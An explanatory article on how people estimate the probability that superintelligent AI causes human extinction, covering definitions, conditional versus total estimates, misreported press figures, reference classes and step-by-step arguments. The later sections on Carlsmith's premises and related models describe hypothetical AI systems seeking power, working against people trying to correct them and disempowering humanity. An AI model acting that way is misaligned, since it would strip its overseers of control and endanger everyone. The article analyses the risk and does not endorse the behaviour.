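# Estimating the probability that superintelligent AI causes human extinction

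## What exactly is being estimated

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think a future AI system could kill every human being. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others find the idea far-fetched. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. Nobody can test the question by experiment, so people who take a position often state a probability. Published estimates range from under 0.01% to 99.99%.

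Part of that spread comes from disagreement about what AI will do, and part comes from people estimating the probability of different events by different dates. Readers can't tell how much the forecasters disagree about AI until they know which event and date each estimate refers to.

### The event

Superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, and definitions vary. Klainerman requires the AI to exceed human ability across all cognitive tasks, a stricter definition that he traces to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in a passage in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that a system becomes very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them.

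Extinction is the death of every human. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, but also any permanent and severe loss of humanity's control or prospects, which some humans may survive. If AI systems permanently ran the world and kept a few million people in comfort with no say in anything, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A plague that killed 99% of people would be neither, provided the survivors recovered.

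The same person can give very different probabilities for different outcomes. Paul Christiano used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what their makers intend. In 2023 he put about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an AI takeover. In September 2026, the month he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that statement in an article about extinction, but it is a conditional prediction about loss of control, with the deaths of most people, not everyone, as a possible result.

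### Credences, odds and other people's opinions

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, not a measured frequency. The journalist Amanda Shendruk objects to extinction estimates for that reason in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), calling a percentage for AI extinction "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, said much the same on CNN in August 2026 about anyone who offers such numbers, presumably including himself. The description is fair, but whether such hunches are worth anything is a separate dispute. Even a hunch has to be about something, and two people who give different numbers don't necessarily disagree if they are estimating different things.

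The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Odds are most useful near 0% and 100%, where a small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in odds. For example, 99% is odds of 99 to 1, while 99.99% is odds of 9,999 to 1, which is about a hundred times higher.

A credence can also either exclude or include other people's opinions. Suppose a hiker at an unmarked fork studies the map and is 80% sure that the hut lies to the left, but two companions who walked the route last summer both say it lies to the right. The 80% is the hiker's independent impression, which is what you would believe from the arguments alone, before giving weight to what others believe. But the companions have been there, and people do misread maps, so the hiker might put only 25% on left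 when choosing a path. This is the all-things-considered estimate, the credence you hold after also weighing other people's views and your own fallibility. The hiker can hold both numbers without contradiction.

At a question-and-answer session in June 2024, Hinton put the risk above 50% based on his own view alone, and at 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account. Newspapers mostly print the lower range, which isn't directly comparable to another person's independent impression because it already includes other people's opinions.

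### Where "p(doom)" came from, and who says what

Such a number is usually called p(doom), short for the probability of doom. The earliest known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, citing a 2023 New York Times article, also dates the term to 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with spreading it. Mostly researchers and forum regulars used the term until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public. It reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views.

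The term has no fixed meaning. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. The table lists well-known estimates with whatever definitions the press reported.

| Person | Figure | Event | Condition | Deadline | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
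| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom", not specified | missing | missing | Scribner |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | extinction, on Shendruk's reading of p(doom) | missing | missing | Shendruk |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | over 80% | extinction, on the same reading | missing | missing | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | missing | missing | Axios |
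| Elon Musk | up to 20% | not specified | missing | missing | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | missing | missing | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | none stated | ten years from September 2026 | Axios |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | above 0% | extinction, on Shendruk's reading | missing | missing | Shendruk |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", not specified | missing | missing | Scribner |

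Only one row has a deadline, and some of the blanks are there because press reports left out details. Yudkowsky, for instance, does attach a condition: the book he wrote with Nate Soares argues that everyone dies if someone builds superhuman AI with present methods. His 95% is therefore compatible with a lower overall chance of extinction if he thinks governments might prevent anyone from building it. The event Amodei is said to be estimating varies between reports. Scribner has him giving 10–25% to "a catastrophic outcome", while International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) applies the same range to "civilizational catastrophe". That article describes the figures of Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky as different numbers on the same claim, but they refer to at least three different claims.

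### The total and the conditional

A conditional estimate is a probability given that something else happens, such as superintelligence being built. An unconditional estimate allows for the chance that it doesn't. Fix a date T, and the two fit together like this:

P(extinction by T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(extinction by T given superintelligence by T) + P(no superintelligence by T) × P(AI-caused extinction by T without it)

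"Extinction" on the left means extinction that AI causes, so asteroids and ordinary wars don't count. The first product covers extinction caused by superintelligent AI, which is what most of the argument is about. The second covers extinction caused by weaker AI, for example by helping someone design a pathogen. Someone who agrees with Pachocki that danger begins below full superintelligence will want to give the second product a non-negligible probability. Raising or lowering the threshold for superintelligence shifts probability from one product to the other, but it shouldn't change the sum.

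Let T be the end of 2036, and consider two people, Ana and Ben. Both put the chance of extinction by T at 20% if superintelligence arrives by then, and the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.1% if it doesn't. Ana thinks superintelligence by T is 80% likely, and Ben thinks it is 5% likely.

- Ana: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.1602, or about 16%.
- Ben: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095, or about 1.1%.

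Ana's total is nearly fifteen times Ben's, even though they agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence would be. A reader who saw only the two totals would think Ben considers superintelligence safe.

People do differ this much about the first factor. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the basic argument for ai safety* holds that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A critic replies that a sensible starting estimate gives any single decade a very small probability. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans rather than AI agents will come up with the new ideas needed for major advances in AI, which puts him near Ben's end of the range, at least for near dates.

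Two people can also agree on the total probability but disagree about its parts. A 50% chance of superintelligence with a 20% conditional risk gives 10%, and so does a 20% chance of superintelligence with a 50% conditional risk. The first person should worry more about the pace of development, and the second about what happens once the system is running. Very low estimates are ambiguous in the same way, because doubt about any one step could produce them. In one forum post, a researcher who was said to put extinction by 2032 at about one in a million was asked whether he meant that human-level AI won't exist by then, that nothing much smarter will, that misaligned systems won't take over, or that a takeover would leave people alive.

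The deadline also applies to the conditional factor. If superintelligence arrives in 2035 and takes five years to kill everyone, extinction comes in 2040, after a 2036 deadline. So someone may put the eventual risk of extinction from superintelligence at 20% but the risk of extinction by 2036, given superintelligence by 2036, at 8%.

Bengio reasoned roughly along these lines in July 2023, when he gave a figure of about 20%. His inputs included a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives a little over 25%, close to his figure. But he was estimating the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome, which need not mean extinction.

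### How one figure lost its definition

Hubinger's original estimate was better defined than most. Replying on X to Coxon's resignation, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." CBS News quoted both sentences. His figure is an unconditional lower bound on the probability that AI kills all humans by about September 2036. He used "we" for the belief that this could happen but "I" for the number, so the figure is his own and not Anthropic's, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains.

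Within days, several other versions of the estimate appeared. The body of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "within the next decade", but the summary at the top says "this decade" and credits the estimate to Anthropic researchers in general. Shendruk quotes the post word for word, but three paragraphs later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". India.com got the date right in its headline, *AI could 'kill all humans' by 2036?*.

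Six years matter here. If the risk ran at a constant yearly rate, 10% by September 2036 would come to about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Going the other way, 10% by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% by September 2036. (Probably nobody thinks the rate is constant, since so much depends on when superintelligence arrives, but the sum gives an idea of the size of the error.)

Other outlets attributed the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger. L'Express says Coxon is convinced of a 10% chance within ten years. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 does the same in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), but keeps the "more than" and cites Business Insider. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) attributes the quotation to Hubinger but wrongly calls him a former employee, confusing him with Coxon.

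This probably happened because two posts were conflated. Coxon had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. Hubinger's reply began "Jacob is correct here", as Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports. Conflating the posts attaches Hubinger's number to Coxon's date, or attributes the number to Coxon.

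The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than" from Hubinger's figure, and the page's description adds the condition that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards". Hubinger had said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, which is a reason for his number, not a condition on it. The added phrase turns his overall estimate into a conditional one, so anyone who expects decent safeguards would lower it.

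He later clarified that present chatbots carry a low risk and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. That places nearly all of his risk in the first product of the formula. Since neither factor can exceed 100%, a product above 10% means that he must put both the probability of superintelligence by 2036 and the probability of extinction given superintelligence above 10%, but his statements don't narrow either number further.

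On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's Newsnight asked Hinton whether he too put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* gives his answer at length, including his view that 1% would be "very foolish" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) has Derbyshire's question in full. Hinton was judging somebody else's figure, and his answer was about 10%, although the question was about more than 10%. By the end of the week, International Business Times Australia listed "Hinton's 10%" beside the other estimates. Given what he said in 2024, the figure looks nearer to his all-things-considered view than to his own impression, but he didn't say which he meant.

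In the same interview, according to 凤凰网, Hinton said that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or less. That change should raise any estimate with a near deadline, even if his opinion of superintelligence hasn't changed, but an estimate with no deadline could stay the same.

For any quoted number, then, it is worth asking:

1. Which event? Extinction, takeover, collapse and "really badly" are different things, and the wider ones should get higher numbers.
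2. By when? "Within the next decade" needs the date on which the person said it.
3. On what condition? If the number assumes superintelligence, multiply by the chance of superintelligence before comparing it with a total.
4. Is it an independent impression or an all-things-considered estimate? Speakers seldom say, and Hinton's two figures differ by a factor of at least two and a half.

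## Starting from reference classes

Insurers can estimate the chance that a new customer will crash her car without knowing how she drives. They look at how often other drivers in her city have crashed, and if they know her age or the model of her car, they narrow the comparison to drivers more like her. The drivers they compare her with are the reference class, and the share who crashed is the base rate. An estimate based on how similar cases turned out is an outside view. An inside view would be based on how she herself drives.

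There are no past cases of superintelligence, so anyone who wants a base rate has to use cases that resemble it in some respect. People have chosen very different ones, including extinct mammals, the steam engine, reactor accidents, false prophecies, and Neanderthals. This choice largely determines the estimate, even before anyone considers AI itself.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The obvious base rate is a plain frequency, k events in n cases. It fails when the event has never happened, because 0 out of 20 gives a probability of zero, and twenty quiet cases don't prove that something is impossible. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule that avoids this:

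P(the event happens in the next case) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every case has the same unknown chance p of ending in the event, that the cases are independent, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 were equally likely before anyone looked. After n cases without the event, each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, which favours the low values. Averaging p with those weights gives

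∫p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2),

which is the rule with k = 0. In effect it adds two imaginary cases to the real ones, one with the event and one without.

The counts in the following examples are illustrative because there is no agreed list of major technologies and researchers disagree about how many other human species existed at the same time as ours.

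- No extinction in 20 major technologies: 1/22, or 4.5%.
- No extinction in 200 major technologies: 1/202, or 0.5%.
- Five other human species, all five lost: 6/7, or 86%.

The first two examples describe the same history. They differ only in whether "major" technologies include just things like printing and electricity or also the sewing machine and the refrigerator. With Laplace's prior, when k is zero the estimate depends only on n, so a person who divides technology more finely gets a lower risk estimate without having learned anything. The choice of prior also matters. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives more initial weight to values of p near 0 and 1 and lowers the estimate from 4.5% to 2.4%.

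All three results are probabilities per technology or per species. They have no time limit and apply only if somebody builds superintelligence, so they aren't directly comparable with a total like Hubinger's.

### Extinction rates

Biologists have much better counts for species. Over the last two million years, about 2 in every 10,000 species (0.02%) died out per century, according to *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation*. Humans probably face a lower risk from natural causes, since they live almost everywhere, in large numbers, and eat almost anything. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment and also defeat our ability to respond.

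*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates a limit on the yearly extinction rate from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If the rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is about one in ten. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the same one-in-ten standard gives a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01% per century.

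These are the firmest numbers anyone has for human extinction, but they don't apply to AI because they assume that the risk has stayed constant or fallen. That is true of asteroids and supervolcanoes but not of anything invented last century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the extinction risk that year was still more than four times their most cautious upper bound.

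How much depends on the starting date is easy to work out. After n years without extinction, Laplace's assumptions give a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that it happens in the next m years. With 200,000 clean years, the chance for the next decade is 0.005%. Start the count in 1945, on the grounds that nuclear weapons opened a new era, and 81 clean years give 11%. That is over 2,000 times higher, from a record that contains no extinctions either way. (The 11% happens to be close to Hubinger's figure, but it mostly reflects how little a short record can rule out.)

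### Technologies, accidents and failed predictions

People who expect little danger usually start from the reference class of past technologies, in which the printing press and the hydrogen bomb each count as one case. Using this class means assuming that superintelligence will be another machine that people own, use and can switch off. None of the past technologies could make its own plans, and critics who think the danger comes from that ability see no reason to think these cases are informative about it.

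Industrial disasters look like a more pessimistic version of the same class, but the base rate depends on which event a forecaster counts. Nearly every powerful new technology has caused a serious accident, but none has killed everyone. To estimate the risk of extinction from the record of serious accidents, a forecaster has to assume that extinction lies on the same scale as Chornobyl, only much further along. But extinction wouldn't fit the pattern of reactor accidents, which end and are followed by engineers redesigning the reactor, because no engineers would survive.

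Another reference class is past predictions of doom. Thomas Malthus feared that population would outgrow the food supply, and in the late 1990s many people expected the Y2K date bug to bring down the world's computers. Neither happened. If warnings about AI belong in this class, the success rate of such warnings appears to be zero.

The essay *On AI Doom* (2026) checks how many of the modern cases resemble this one. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did the calculation and mostly stopped worrying. Biologists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed it under safety rules a year later, but they hadn't been predicting extinction. Black holes from the Large Hadron Collider frightened the public but not physicists, and climate experts don't expect climate change to kill everyone. The essay accepts only nuclear weapons as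 a close match, because experts shared that fear and it lasted, and it credits a lot of diplomacy with preventing the worst so far. On that reading, the class of failed predictions shrinks to about one case.

Another difficulty is that a warning people act on can look like a false alarm afterwards. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion on Y2K repairs, and many systems would have failed without them. A forecaster could also collect ignored warnings instead of false alarms. In 2019, for example, after decades of advice to prepare for a pandemic, the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks in stock against an estimated need of 3.5 billion.

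Yudkowsky's forecast about nanotechnology comes up more than any other failed prediction because he was the one who made it. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and thought it virtually certain that somebody would misuse it, with enough power to destroy the planet. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, treats this as evidence that Yudkowsky habitually makes dramatic and overconfident forecasts. Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked his examples and that Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but still thinks the case is relevant, since few people of that age found an organization because they expect a technology to kill everyone. A critic in the same discussion replied that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record.

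In 1999, Yudkowsky forecast that Drexler-style nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) would arrive by 2010. It didn't, so nobody found out whether it would have been fatal. The episode therefore counts more against his sense of timing than against his view of what a dangerous technology would do once it existed.

### Meeting a more capable species

People who expect the worst often compare superintelligence to a new species. *Homo sapiens* once shared the world with Neanderthals, Denisovans and other humans, and only *Homo sapiens* is left. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of the others to extinction. The 86% figure comes from this comparison. It assumes that AI would compete with people for the same things, that greater ability decides such contests, and that humans would now lose.

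The count of five extinctions in five cases includes only species that died out. Nobody knows how many of them our ancestors drove to extinction and how many died out for other reasons, and some left descendants among us by interbreeding. The great apes also live alongside a more capable species, and all seven species of chimpanzee, bonobo, gorilla and orangutan still exist. Adding them gives five extinctions in twelve cases, and Laplace's rule then gives a probability of 6/14, or 43%.

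A wider class gives a much lower figure. About 543 vertebrate species are known to have disappeared since 1900, while *Vertebrates on the brink* evaluated 29,400. That is a loss of 1.8% in about 120 years, which is about 75 times the background rate but far below 43%. The class "species that live beside a more capable one" can therefore give 86%, 43% or under 2%, depending on which species are included. The lower figures are also less reassuring than they look. Gorillas survive only in the places that people leave them, and a similar outcome for humans would count as an existential catastrophe.

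A base rate drawn from conquests of one society by another might also be high for takeover but low for extinction. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and disease, violence and hardship killed most of their people, yet millions of their descendants are alive today.

### The survivorship problem

Humanity's record of survival is flawed evidence about extinction risk because nobody would be left to record an extinction. If the nuclear age were perfectly safe on 1,000 planets and had a 50% chance of killing everyone on each of another 1,000, about 500 of the dangerous planets would survive. Their historians would see the same record without extinctions as historians on the safe planets.

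A historian who doesn't know whether her planet is safe or dangerous can count the planets with surviving historians. There are 1,000 safe ones and 500 dangerous ones, which gives odds of 2 to 1 that hers is safe, so the clean record is some evidence of safety. Some philosophers answer that she was bound to see a clean record on either kind of planet, so the odds should stay at 1 to 1 and the record is no evidence at all. Failed predictions of extinction have the same flaw as evidence. Nobody would be left to confirm a correct one, so every such prediction that people have been able to check has been wrong.

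For natural risks, survivorship bias weakens the evidence only slightly. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled a species that must pass some step, such as inventing writing or science, before it can study its own past. If extinction were very likely each year, the rare species that passed the step would mostly have done so quickly and would look back on a short history, whereas humans look back on a long one. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for survivorship always raised the bounds by less than a factor of two. The record becomes uninformative only if science has to take nearly 200,000 years, with practically no chance of arriving early, which they find implausible. They also checked their bounds against other mammals, asteroid impacts and mass extinctions, which humans can study whether or not they were ever in danger themselves.

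There is no such check for new technology, because no other species has built nuclear weapons or AI. Near misses and smaller disasters help a little, since people survive to report them, but how close a near miss came to disaster is a matter of judgement.

### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that many estimates called outside views in discussions of AI use no reference class at all. The term originally meant ignoring the details of a case and using the statistics of similar ones, as an insurer does. Kokotajlo found people using it for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, trusting a gut feeling about what is rare, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both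 his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

He thinks these methods get credit they haven't earned, though he doesn't object to most of the methods themselves. There is some evidence for using reference classes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that using comparison classes was associated with greater accuracy in that project, a large forecasting tournament team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. That result doesn't support the argument "this sounds weird, so on the outside view it's unlikely". Some readers replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term. That seems right, but a forecaster who says "outside view" should be able to name the reference class.

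Kokotajlo also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which involves fewer cases and looser similarities. By that standard, nearly every comparison people have proposed for superintelligence is an analogy. The mammals are numerous but not similar, and there are only a handful of other human species, which are perhaps more similar. To illustrate reasoning by analogy, he describes a person torn between thinking of AI as a technology and thinking of it as a new intelligent species.

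The public argument is stuck on the same choice of reference class. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list catastrophic risks that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chornobyl. David Shariatmadari, in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025), answers with Malthus, Y2K and Yudkowsky's own nanotechnology forecast, which he shortens to a claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. He concedes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Both lists are accurate, but neither can settle whether AI belongs on it, and adding examples wouldn't help.

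### Whether any class fits

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no usable reference class exists for AI extinction. A base rate is reliable only to the extent that the process that produced the old cases resembles the process that will produce the new one. The resemblance is very close for coin flips. It is weaker for car accidents, where a different choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, an error insurers can tolerate. It is weaker still for elections and wars, and even weaker for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents, and find that none of them helps to estimate whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people would lose control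 of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds no precedent or close analogy from which to infer a probability.

Tetlock holds that uniqueness is a matter of degree. Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* advises forecasters to look for comparison classes even when an event seems to have none. In 2015 no country had left the eurozone, so a Greek exit seemed unprecedented. Tetlock replied that it could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened many times.

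The range of results for AI favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because an insurer could not set a premium from estimates this far apart. Changing the reference class from 200 technologies to five human species raises the probability from 0.5% to 86%, a factor of more than 170, whereas the insurer's choice of data changed the estimate by a fifth. The difference is even larger in odds, which rise from 1:201 to 6:1.

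Tetlock's advice has a good record, but on other kinds of questions. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain that the tournaments used questions which experts had judged beforehand to be between 10% and 90% likely, and which would resolve soon, so that forecasters could learn from their mistakes. An estimate of 20% for AI extinction falls inside that range, but the question won't resolve soon, and if extinction happens there will be no feedback. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events get rarer. They say that nobody knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears, and that nobody will ever know how lucky the world has been to avoid a third world war. Even for the easier question of when AI will match people at most valuable work, there are too few resolved forecasts to check methods against, as Sarma,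 Bhatt and colleagues found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Tetlock is right that a reference class can always be found, but finding one is the easy part. The three classes for the Greek question could have disagreed too. Using them was worthwhile because forecasters could check, over hundreds of questions, whether people who did so made more accurate forecasts, and nobody can check that for extinction.

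Yet Narayanan and Kapoor can't avoid comparisons entirely. They observe that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion, which already treats one unprecedented event as less likely than others, or at least as less worth preparing for. Tetlock and colleagues make this point against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who wanted precaution against extreme events without the forecasters' probabilities. They argue that separating the threats worth money from the frivolous ones requires a judgement of likelihood, even if people don't state it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a rough ranking is different from a percentage, and they do allow that history offers qualitative lessons. Their main question, which is a separate one, is whether a government may act on such a percentage.

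A compromise is to find reference classes for parts of the event. There are no records of superintelligences escaping control, but there are records of how often engineers meet deadlines and how often software does something its makers didn't intend. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and others suggest a related approach of forecasting short-run events that might be early steps towards a catastrophe. They caution that this helps only if the events really are precursors. Deciding whether they are takes a theory of how the catastrophe would happen, which is an inside view.

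### What a base rate can do

A base rate can still give an estimate somewhere to start. Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether superintelligence would be more like a technology or more like a rival species. She gives 90% of the weight to the 20 technologies and 10% to the five human species:

0.90 × 4.5% + 0.10 × 86% = 12.7%

Two-thirds of the result comes from the class she thinks is probably wrong. Counting 200 technologies instead of 20 lowers the total only to 9%, while keeping the 20 and cutting the weight on the rival species to 1% lowers it to 5.4%. Arguing about how finely to divide the history of technology is therefore mostly a waste of time. She would do better to ask what would make an AI system behave like a competitor and how likely anyone is to build such a system.

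The starting probability also determines who has to provide evidence, and how much. Someone who starts at 0.5% needs a strong argument to get to 10% and a far stronger one to get to 90%. Someone who starts at 86% needs reasons to expect survival, and can't argue that "it has never happened before", because in their reference class it has happened every time. People who start from different probabilities can therefore find the same argument equally persuasive and still reach very different estimates.

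She should count each consideration only once. If she gave the rival-species class its 10% because AI systems may pursue goals of their own, she has already raised her estimate for that reason, and she shouldn't raise it again when she comes to the argument about goals. Likewise, she shouldn't lower it twice because AI is "just a technology".

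## Working through the argument step by step

An inside view of AI extinction starts from how it would happen. The usual method is to break the path into steps, ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The equation holds for any events, so anyone who disputes an estimate built this way has to dispute the steps or the numbers.

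### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises. He was writing about AI systems that meet a lower bar than superintelligence. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to predict what power would do for them.

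Carlsmith thinks losing control of such a system would differ from an ordinary accident such as radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the effort. A planning system has a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives, so it could work against the people trying to correct it.

Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The deadline is 2070.

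| Premise | Credence | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized tools that don't plan may do the work as well |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and testing may catch much of the rest |
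| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may already have made people careful |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | $1 trillion is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far from a takeover |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems might create a good future anyway |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

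In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. Small changes to the factors can double a product of six. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would be enough, and few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these claims. When he tried the lowest and highest values he found plausible, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

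He also regards the product as a lower bound, because an AI catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For instance, a laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate doesn't include people using AI to do terrible things.

Extinction is also not one of the argument's six factors, so estimating its probability requires a seventh factor for the chance that everyone then dies. If that chance were 50%, the original 5.1% would fall to 2.6%.

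### Five chances to avoid it

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also arrived at 2.6%, by a different route, in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He named five things that could each prevent catastrophe, and multiplied the chances that they fail:

- Somebody builds superintelligent agents: 90%. Companies are spending trillions and already want AI that carries out plans, though agents might not work well or governments might ban them.
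- Present training methods leave the agents catastrophically misaligned: 30%. He expects that rewarding good behaviour in enough different situations will usually be enough.
- Deliberate work on alignment fails too: 30%. Researchers can rerun a model as often as they like, look inside it, and get help from earlier AI systems.
- People don't shut the technology down after a near miss: 40%. He thinks an AI would probably make a failed attempt before a successful one, and he compares the likely reaction to the retreat from nuclear power after Chornobyl.
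- The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone: 80%. It might need experiments that it couldn't hide, or no cheap technology for the purpose may exist.

The multiplication is correct, since 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.0259, or about 2.6%. He first set the last factor at 70%, which would give 2.3%, but raised it to 80% after learning that a dangerous model could probably run on a personal computer.

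The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI, and it includes disempowerment as well as extinction. He estimates a further risk of about 8% that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Quoting 2.6% as his p(doom) would therefore leave out about three-quarters of the risk he sees.

The two alignment factors lower his estimate the most. Together they give 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%, so he is 91% confident that superintelligence would turn out aligned one way or another. A reader who finds both 30% figures reasonable can test them by asking whether 91% also seems reasonable.

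### Other ways to divide the problem

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, took a different approach in a 2023 talk. She treated thinking as a resource, like petrol, and asked how much of it would go towards bad futures once machines do most of the world's thinking. She guessed that 28% of AI labour would come from agents, meaning systems with goals of their own, and the rest from tools. The agents would control half of their own labour, because they would have to spend the other half on the work people gave them. They would also capture 20% of the tools' labour. Half of their goals would be bad:

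(0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.142

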